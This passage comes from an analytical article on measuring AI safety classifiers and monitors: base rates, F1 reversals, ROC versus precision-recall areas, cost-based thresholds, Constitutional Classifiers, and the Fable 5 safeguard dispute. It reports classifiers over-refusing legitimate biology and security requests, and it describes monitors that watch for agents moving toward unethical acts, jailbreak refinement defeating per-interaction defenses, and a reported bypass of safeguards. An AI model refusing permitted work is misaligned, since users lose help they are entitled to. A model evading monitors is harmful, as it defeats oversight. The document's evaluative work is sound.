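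Axelsson then applies the same calculation to software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He imagines a small network with a couple of dozen users that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect about ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. If the software catches every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms are right at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are right at a rate of 1 in 1,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms are right at the lower false-alarm rate.

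The network has one security officer, who also has other duties. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would already distrust an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also mentions old advice that burglars should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A detector with low precision can therefore weaken security because people learn to ignore it.

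In the results published at the time, all the systems he examined that looked for unusual behavior had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close to what he required, including the best one in a large test for DARPA, the US military research agency. But that test used simulated traffic, so the best systems' false-alarm rates might have been higher on a real network.

The number of false alarms also depends on the unit the software judges. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, judging records one at a time produces ten false alarms a day, while judging them in groups of ten produces one. The base rate is the same either way. Axelsson used groups of ten and acknowledged that a fuller analysis would need different units for different kinds of attack.

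### How F1 can reverse a ranking

Many evaluations of classifiers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. It can be written as

F1 = 2π*D* / (π + *q*),

where *q* is the flag rate, π*D* + (1 − π)*F*. Both the base rate and the flag rate appear in the formula, so F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test set.

Suppose detector X catches 95% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and detector Y catches 80% at 0.2%.

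| Share of cases that are harmful | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

X does better than the other classifier on a balanced test set but much worse when harm is rare. The two do equally well when about 20% of cases are harmful, a far larger share than most operators will see. X can therefore look better simply because the test set's designers collected equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

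Even a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced set, where its detection rate is 100% and its precision is 50%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its F1 would be 0.002.

Choosing a threshold by F1 implicitly sets how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even though the designer never chose that number. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of harmful cases and the number of flags. Flagging one more case, with probability *p* of being harmful, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.90, the threshold that achieves it flags cases with at least a 45% chance of being harmful. If the best is 0.10, the threshold flags cases with at least a 5% chance, which treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms.

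*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured a reversal of this kind in detectors for AI-generated images. It compared a combination of several detectors with the best single detector in it, using 1,000 real photographs of faces and 1,000 AI-generated images of faces. A false alarm here is a real photograph that the detector labels AI-generated.

| | Combination | Best single detector |
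|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 90.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Accuracy, balanced set | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| F1, balanced set | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| Precision if 1% of images are AI-generated | 13% | 57% |
| F1 if 1% of images are AI-generated | 0.23 | 0.69 |

(The last row follows from the published rates.)

The single detector and the combination each made 106 mistakes in 2,000 images, but only 7 of the single detector's mistakes were false alarms, compared with 66 of the combination's. This makes almost no difference to F1 on a balanced set. When only 1% of images are AI-generated, however, an alarm from the single detector is more than four times as likely to be correct as one from the combination.

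The reversal starts from a near tie, and the single detector's false-alarm rate is based on only seven photographs. The measured rates may also be too optimistic, because all the real photographs checked had one set of JPEG compression settings and all the AI-generated ones had another, so a detector could have told them apart by those settings alone. On a second test set of 80 screenshots, Singh and colleagues could not distinguish either system's performance from chance. The formula corrects for a different base rate, but not for images unlike those in the test.

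### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, or recall, as the threshold changes. Many researchers prefer it to the ROC curve when harmful cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and two detectors each catch 90. If one raises 100 false alarms and the other 1,000, their precision is 47% and 8%, but their points on an ROC plot are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

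ROC and precision-recall plots contain the same information once the base rate is known. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that if one detector's curve is nowhere below another's in one plot, the same is true in the other. The plots can therefore rank two detectors differently only when their curves cross.

The dispute is mostly about the areas under the curves. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally better when one class is rare. They write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

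AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of *F*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)

Both formulas set the threshold *t* at the score of each harmful case in turn. *F*(*t*) is the false-alarm rate at that threshold, and *q*(*t*) is the flag rate. The area under the ROC curve weights the false-alarm rates at these thresholds equally, while the area under the precision-recall curve divides each one by the flag rate, which gives more weight to false alarms at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few cases.

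The earlier ten-prompt example shows the effect. From highest score to lowest, the prompts are harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmless. In two places, a harmless prompt ranks directly above a harmful one, so a designer could improve the ranking by swapping either pair.

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.79 |
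| Third and fourth prompts swapped | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Sixth and seventh prompts swapped | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is the mean of the precision at each harmful prompt. Each swap raises the ROC area by 0.04, but the swap near the top raises average precision by 0.05 and the lower one by only 0.02. McDermott and colleagues prove that the ROC area weights such swaps equally and average precision favors those near the top, whatever the base rate. They argue that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on class imbalance alone.

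They also show that using the precision-recall area to choose a model can harm groups in which positive cases are rarer. Cases from such groups tend to have lower scores, so improving their ranking adds less to the area. In a simulation, 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other. Improving the overall precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group, and under the more realistic of two procedures it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. On real data sets the effect was mild, and inconsistent where the groups had similar base rates. A safety classifier that serves several languages could have this problem if harmful requests are much more common in one of them.

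The researchers searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim in favor of the area under the precision-recall curve. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The paper cited most often argues for using the curve when classes are imbalanced, but not for using the area under it.

McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when the use of a model is unknown or when misses are very harmful, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern. Safety classifiers don't fit this division well. Their misses can be very harmful, but recommending the ROC area for that reason assumes the operator will set a low threshold, as a doctor screening for cancer might. An operator who can refuse only one harmless request in a thousand has to use a high threshold,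 so the ranking of the highest-scoring requests matters even though misses are serious. The precision-recall area gives that part of the ranking more weight, but it still averages over thresholds that the operator won't use.

The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate in the test set. Random scoring gives an area about equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced set but impressive when 1 case in 1,000 is harmful. On the balanced set of faces, average precision was 0.996 for the single detector and 0.990 for the combination, and each ROC area matched the average precision to three decimals. Switching to precision-recall curves therefore gains little if the test set stays balanced.

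*Master Your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2020) proposes a way to compare results from test sets with different base rates. It recalculates precision, and measures built on precision such as F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, as if each test set had the same chosen base rate.

### Precision at a stated base rate

The same recalculation is also useful for a single threshold. An evaluator measures *D* and *F* on any mix of cases, then calculates precision using the base rate expected in deployment. Two evaluations from 2026 do this.

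*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can detect that an AI agent is heading toward an unethical act before the agent commits it. It has 1,000 sequences of actions, with each unethical sequence paired with an ethical one. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. For instance, an agent may revise the scoring rules for university admissions in order to favor chosen candidates later.

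The main results are F1 scores on the balanced set, but the researchers also report precision at a base rate of 8%.

| Monitor | F1, balanced set | Unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.627 | 44.5% | 82.8% | 0.66 |

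(The last column follows from the two before it.)

Gemma beats GPT-5.4 on the balanced set but falls behind it at a base rate of 8%, where about two thirds of Gemma's alarms would be false. The two Qwen monitors also switch order. Balanced F1 scores also make some weak monitors look better than they are. The smallest Qwen3 model, without reasoning, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is what a monitor gets by flagging everything. GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.613.

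The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. None of the models in the table met both conditions. These cutoffs are a choice, and an operator who can check alarms easily might accept Gemma's low precision in return for fewer misses.

The 8% base rate is also questionable. It comes from the share of malicious messages in collections of user conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may misbehave at a different rate. The figure may be high even for user messages, since annotators found about 0.2% of the Taiwanese assistant's traffic described earlier to be unsafe. If 1 sequence in 1,000 were unethical, Gemma's precision would fall to about 0.6%.

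GPT-5.4's perfect precision would be harder to rely on at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The model raised no false alarms on about 500 ethical sequences, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. With that false-alarm rate, its precision would be 91% at a base rate of 8%, but only about 10% at 1 in 1,000. Restating precision for a lower base rate therefore requires a more exact measurement of the false-alarm rate.

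In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose a way to evaluate defenses against fraud in which a caller uses AI to impersonate someone. They count an attack as prevented only if the victim doesn't do what the attacker wants, so a correct warning that comes too late gets no credit. Their example is a hypothetical defense that prevents 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate calls alone.

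| Share of calls that are attacks | Legitimate calls left alone | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 47.4% |

The first and last rows nearly match because attacks and false alarms are both ten times rarer in the last row. In the odds formula, dividing both the prior odds and *F* by ten leaves the result unchanged.

Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since operators seldom know the true one. They also warn against taking the false-alarm rate from deliberately difficult legitimate calls, where it may be higher than on ordinary traffic. An operator can raise the base rate by checking only certain calls, such as those that request a large transfer. This improves precision without changing the detector, but the defense no longer covers attacks in other calls.

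### When low precision is acceptable

A detector whose alarms are 99% false can still be useful, depending on what the operator does with an alarm. Ho and colleagues give the example of a callback before a large transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, derive a break-even point for acting on predictions, with cardiac arrest in hospital as one of their examples. Let *k* be the cost of responding to an alarm, as a fraction of the harm from an event that nobody prevents. Let *e* be the chance that the response prevents the harm when the alarm is right. The saving, as a share of the loss with no detector, is

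saving = *D* × (*e* − *k* / precision).

By responding to an alarm, the operator loses *k* and prevents an average of precision × *e* units of harm, so responding is worthwhile whenever precision exceeds *k*/*e*.

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.9%, and each exchange it flags goes to a second check that stops 90% of the harmful ones. The second check is worth running if it costs less than about 0.8% of the harm from a missed harmful exchange. Serious harms easily meet this condition when the check is another classifier, which costs a tiny fraction of a cent to run. The first stage of Anthropic's filter passes 5.5% of traffic to the second, so its precision could not exceed 0.2% if 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful.

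The break-even point shows only that using the detector is better than doing nothing. A different threshold might be better still. In the two-normals example, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% false-alarm rate, refusing every flagged request beats having no filter if one miss is worse than 133 false alarms. But that threshold is the best one only if a miss is as bad as 838 false alarms. An operator who considers a miss as bad as 500 false alarms gains from the filter but would gain more by raising the threshold.

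Low precision is a more serious objection when people have to read every alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers for a service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day would get about 10,000 alarms a day, of which 90 would be correct in this example. Reading them all might still be justified if the harms were grave enough, but the operator may not have the staff, and tired reviewers may start dismissing real cases. The objection is also strong if the response is to close someone's account or report them to the police, since either would seriously harm an innocent user.

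### Pooling evidence from many exchanges

An operator can judge alarms together instead of one at a time. In network security, according to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals.

Repeated alarms can overcome a very low base rate. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only harmful requests, and the classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, each alarm on an account multiplies the odds that it belongs to an attacker by 90.

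| Result for one account | Chance that it belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| First exchange flagged | 0.9% |
| First two exchanges flagged | 45% |
| First three exchanges flagged | 98.6% |

The independence assumption is often wrong. If a chemistry student's first question causes a false alarm, the next two on the same subject probably will too. The number of unflagged exchanges matters as well, since an ordinary account with 300 exchanges will have three false alarms on average. An attacker can also avoid building up a record by opening new accounts.

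*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) pools prompts from the traffic as a whole. It builds on a finding by Davies and colleagues that attackers who keep refining a jailbreak can get past even the strongest defenses that inspect one interaction at a time. The method tests whether the model's internal activations on a batch of prompts differ from those on harmless traffic, using a two-sample test, which judges whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. It needs a reference set free of attacks but no examples of attacks. It also identifies which features of the activations differ, which could help investigators find the prompts responsible. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

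A simpler batch test, which only counts flags, shows why pooling can work. Suppose a classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% reads a million exchanges. If none is harmful, it will flag about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. If 1,000 are harmful, it will flag about 10,890. The extra 890 flags are nearly nine standard deviations, so the operator can be almost certain that something has changed, even though only 8% of the flagged exchanges are harmful.

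The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. If harmless traffic changes and the rate rises to 1.09%, the number of flags increases by about as much as it would with 1,000 attacks. A test on activations has the same problem, because new harmless topics can also make a batch differ from the reference. Even if the rate stays at 1%, small attacks are hard to detect. With 100 harmful exchanges in the million, the expected excess is 89 flags, less than one standard deviation.

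Batch tests have their own base rate, the share of batches that contain an attack. Suppose an operator tests one batch a day, 1 batch in 100 contains an attack, and the test has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Slightly fewer than half of its alarms will be correct. But the test will raise only about seven alarms a year, few enough for a security team to investigate them all.

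## Choosing the false-alarm rate

The 1% limit in many evaluations is a convention. Researchers report detection rates at 0.1%, 1% and 5% because round numbers make papers easy to compare. Statisticians test at the 5% level for much the same reason. Ronald Fisher called that level convenient in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). An operator needs a better reason than convention, because a 1% limit means 10,000 interruptions a day on a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, but only two on a service with 200.

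An operator can base the limit on the false-alarm rate on how many alarms staff can review, how much false alarms harm users, or the expected loss from both false alarms and missed detections.

### Starting from review capacity

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and has ten reviewers who can each read 100 flagged exchanges a day. If the classifier catches all 100 harmful exchanges, the reviewers have time for 900 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.09%. If harmful and harmless traffic both double and the team doesn't grow, the limit falls to 0.04%.

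This calculation doesn't require judging how bad a miss is. But it assumes the size of the review team is fixed, and if the harms are serious enough, the operator should hire more reviewers instead of raising the threshold.

The operator could also drop the fixed threshold and have reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring exchanges each day. This keeps the workload constant, but the score needed for review changes from day to day. During a large attack, some harmful exchanges would go unreviewed because others scored higher.

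### Starting from harm to users

A low false-alarm rate can still affect many people, because users send many messages. If a user has *n* harmless exchanges and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ, where *F* is the false-alarm rate per exchange.

| False-alarm rate per exchange | At least one in 100 exchanges | At least one in 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
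| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.38% | 32% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

An operator who wants fewer than 5% of users to get any false alarms over 1,000 exchanges needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per exchange, a tenth of the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its filter.

False alarms are rarely independent, though. Dependence changes how many users have false alarms but not the average number of false alarms, which at a 0.05% rate is one for every two users with 1,000 exchanges each.

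| Pattern of false alarms, averaging 0.05% | Users with at least one | Average number for those users |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same rate for everyone | 39% | 1.3 |
| Independent bursts of five | 10% | 5.3 |
| All on 1% of users, whose rate is 5% | 1% | 50 |

In the last row, 99% of users never see a false alarm, and the other 1% get one in every 20 exchanges. The service may be close to useless for that 1%, even though the average false-alarm rate looks excellent. An operator who wants to limit harm to users therefore needs to cap the rate for each group likely to be affected, such as chemistry students or nurses, as well as for all traffic.

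### Starting from expected cost

The third method needs a number *k*, which is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The operator counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as *k*, then finds the threshold with the lowest expected loss, as in the Bayes design. For the two-normals example, the table gives the total loss for a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| One miss is worth | No filter | 0.1% limit | 1% limit | 5% limit | Best false-alarm rate |
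|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10,200 | 50,100 | 0.007% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 12,500 | 50,900 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 54,600 | 35,000 | 58,800 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 537,000 | 260,000 | 138,000 | 6.7% |

The 1% limit results in the least combined harm from misses and false alarms of the three in only one row. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, having no filter results in less harm than any of them.

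Estimating *k* is the hard part, because most missed requests lead to no harm and a very few might contribute to a disaster. Suppose one miss in 100,000 leads to $10 million in damage, and a wrongly refused user would pay 10 cents to avoid the interruption. A miss then costs $100 on average, as much as 1,000 false alarms. All three inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the best false-alarm rate would change with them. The calculation is still useful for ruling out false-alarm limits that no plausible value of *k* would justify.

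#### Equal-cost lines

On an ROC plot, operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. Its slope is

[(1 − π) / π] × [*C*(alarm) / *C*(miss)],

which is also the Bayes threshold on the likelihood ratio.

The slope depends on both the base rate and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds about 10,000 false alarms, while raising the detection rate by one point catches one more harmful exchange. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator needs ten more points of detection to make up for one more point of false alarms, so the slope is 10. If harm were ten times rarer, each point of detection would catch a tenth as many harmful exchanges, and the slope would be 100.

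At a 1% false-alarm limit, the detector has a 75% detection rate. The line through this point rises ten percentage points in detection for each additional percentage point of false alarms, so it also passes through 85% detection at 2% false alarms and 65% detection at zero. An operator with these costs would have no reason to prefer any of the three points.

Lines farther up and to the left represent lower expected loss. The best threshold is at the point where a line with the right slope, moved down and to the right from above the curve, first touches it. With a slope of 10, that point is at a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the slope is 9,999, so the line is almost vertical and touches the curve very near the left edge.

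#### Cost curves

Each set of equal-cost lines describes one base rate and one pair of costs. Drummond and Holte proposed a plot that covers all of them in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000) and developed it further in *Cost Curves* (2006). Its horizontal axis combines the base rate and the costs into one number between 0 and 1:

*w* = π*C*(miss) / [π*C*(miss) + (1 − π)*C*(alarm)].

The vertical axis shows *w*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *w*)*F*, the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every case wrong. Each threshold is a point on the ROC plot but a straight line on this one, running from *F* on the left to the miss rate, 1 − *D*, on the right. The line for flagging nothing rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. A threshold is worth using only where its line is below both. The detector's cost curve follows the lowest threshold line at each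 value of *w*.

For example, Singh and colleagues compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of detectors. The single detector's line runs from 0.007 to 0.099 and the combination's from 0.066 to 0.040, and they cross at *w* = 0.5. Below that point, the single detector is better. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the combination is better only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who knows *w* only roughly can see from the plot whether the choice of detector depends on the exact value, and how much worse the wrong choice would be. On an ROC plot, the operator would have to compare slopes.

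### Hand's objection to the area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve seems to avoid the question of costs. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand argued that it answers the question implicitly, and differently for each classifier. His argument has three steps:

1. Let *c* be the false alarm's share of the two costs, *C*(alarm) / [*C*(alarm) + *C*(miss)]. Each threshold is the best one for a particular value of *c*, which equals the posterior probability of harm at that threshold.
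2. Draw a random case from the traffic and use its score as the threshold. This also draws a value of *c*.
3. Average the expected cost over all such draws. The result is 2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC).

Ranking classifiers by area is therefore the same as ranking them by average cost, where each classifier's own scores determine the weight given to each cost ratio. The earlier detectors A and B, which both have an area of 0.90, show this effect on a balanced test set. About 19% of B's weight goes to cost ratios that treat a miss as more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, while none of A's does. Hand objected that the severity of a miss depends on the problem, so it can't vary with the classifier under test.

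He proposed the H measure, which averages over one fixed distribution of *c* for every classifier. His default distribution suits safety classifiers poorly because it peaks where the two errors are equally bad. It puts only about three millionths of its weight on values of *c* at which a miss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator can substitute another distribution, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos later proposed a default that shifts with the base rate.

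Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC* (2011) by dropping his assumption that the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case and *c* is equally likely to take any value, the expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, with the same cost weights for every classifier. They added that anyone who wants to consider only the best thresholds can use the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve.

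The area under the ROC curve is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Computing it requires no assumptions about how serious each kind of error is, so it doesn't tell an operator how serious the consequences of running the classifier will be. Flach and colleagues show that the area can be a consistent average, but it averages over operators who pick thresholds without regard to those consequences. Someone choosing a threshold for a safety classifier is trying to take them into account.

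A fixed false-alarm rate has a similar weakness, because the limit that suits one detector may not suit another. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 1% limit is the best choice for Detector B if a miss is as bad as about 760 false alarms. Detector A already reaches an 80% detection rate with almost no false alarms, so 1% would be the best choice for it only if a miss were as bad as about 50,000 false alarms. An operator free to choose would run A at a much stricter limit. But if review capacity or harm to users sets the limit, it applies equally to both detectors, and comparing them at 1% is fair.

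### A cost function that a whole field adopted

Speaker recognition researchers agreed on shared values for the costs and the base rate. In its regular evaluations, NIST scored systems with a detection cost function, which is the expected-cost formula with those values fixed. Up to 2008, a miss counted as much as ten false alarms, and 1% of recordings were assumed to be by the target speaker. The equal-cost slope was therefore 9.9, almost the same as for a safety classifier with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 when a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

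For the main test in 2010, NIST made the two errors equally costly and cut the assumed share to 0.1%, which raised the slope to 999. Divided by the cost of accepting nobody, the function became

(1 − *D*) + 999*F*.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% now carried the same penalty as missing every target, so a system tuned to a 1% rate would have received ten times the penalty of one that always answered no.

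NIST stipulated these values, and the actual share of target recordings in the test data didn't have to match them. Participants knew the values in advance and had to set their own thresholds. NIST reported the cost at each participant's threshold alongside the lowest cost any threshold would have achieved, so readers could tell a poor detector from a poorly chosen threshold.

Safety researchers have no comparable agreement. One cost function wouldn't suit both a chatbot that refuses requests and a monitor that queues them for review, but the field could agree on a few. Even debatable cost functions would make developers state their target operating point.

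### Two stages, two limits: Constitutional Classifiers

The first version of Anthropic's filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this refusal rate and the computation the filter required limited how widely Anthropic could deploy it.

For later versions, the researchers aimed to flag 0.1% of WildChat. This target looks like a round number chosen to be well below a rate that had proved too high, and they don't derive it from costs. The final system's 0.05% comes from its shadow deployment in December 2025.

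The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the progress. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and compared it with three newer ones.

| System | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
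| Two stages, both language models | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The final system refuses about a third less often than the rebuilt version. It refuses more often than either of the two intermediate designs, and its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute. It also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the other two-stage system. The refusal rates come from different periods and from traffic to different Claude models, so small differences are hard to interpret.

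#### Why the first stage can flag so much

The probe flags 5.5% of traffic. If it refused those exchanges, it would interrupt 110 times as many as the whole system does. It only escalates them, so more than 99% of the affected users get their answer as usual.

The detection rate of a two-stage system is the first stage's detection rate multiplied by the share of those detections that the second stage confirms. The false-alarm rate is calculated the same way. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 90% of them, the system catches 89%. The second stage can't recover harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, so the first stage's threshold has to be low. For the version with two language models, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of their collected attacks and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

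Computing cost, rather than harm to users, determines how much traffic the first stage may escalate. In the version with two language models, the first cost a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second model on one exchange costs 1 unit, the system cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The final system uses a probe as its first stage, which costs almost nothing, and cost about 0.055 units per exchange. This is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the eightfold saving the researchers report. Because the first stage is nearly free, escalating twice as much traffic would nearly double the total cost.

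*Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes a later system with the same structure, a cybersecurity filter for Claude Opus 5 in which a probe reads every request and passes any it flags to a second model.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made a very different choice for Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use because of its hacking abilities. It came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On its launch page, Anthropic said the safeguards affected under 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that they were "stricter than would be ideal".

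This figure can't be compared directly with the weapons filter's 0.05% because it counts sessions instead of queries, covers more subjects, and includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag. If a session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, which is still about five times the weapons filter's rate.

Weighing the expected harm from misses and false alarms supports a lower threshold for Fable 5. Sending a request to another good model does less harm than refusing it, and a miss is worse when the model is more capable. In the two-normals example, treating a miss as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms instead of 100 raises the best false-alarm rate from 0.12% to 6.7%.

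#### Complaints from security and biology users

Objections came within a day. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, reported a complaint from Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology, according to the Italian technology site ilSoftware.it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" also set them off, though Fable later answered it normally.

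The flags were concentrated in a few subjects, so individual complaints are consistent with an average of under 5%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports the same pattern at organizations that test models. Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

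An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. Fable blocked 43 of them, or 36%, including all 15 questions on high-school biology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. If each question had an independent 36% chance of being blocked, all 15 biology questions would be blocked about once in five million tries. The test is small and unreviewed, but the difference between subjects is too large to be chance, and a biology teacher using Fable at the time would have seen far more false alarms than an economist.

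The effect of a flag also varied by product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, flagged requests sent through the programming interface were refused unless the customer had turned on this fallback. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

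#### What counts as a false alarm

Many of these blocks were deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

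The false-alarm rate depends on who labels the cases. Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses classes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, as high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it. A professional tester would call that block a false alarm, but an evaluator using Anthropic's categories would count it as a detection. Anthropic lists debugging and reverse engineering of malware as benign, so both the tester and the evaluator would count blocking those as a false alarm.

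#### Anthropic's changes

The first change came after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules on which biology content is off limits and retrained the classifier on them. In the company's testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* notes that virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. If nearly all biology queries fell back at launch, roughly 15% of the same mix of queries would still fall back after the change.

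With Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic also cut cybersecurity interventions per session by around 60% for users of its coding tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. It quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of them.

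Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that part of the 60% comes from allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filter blocked. Allowing a category of requests reduces flags even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 85% is also ambiguous. In August it referred to biology-related fallbacks in general, but the September announcement applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives detection rates before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better ranking and how much from flagging less.

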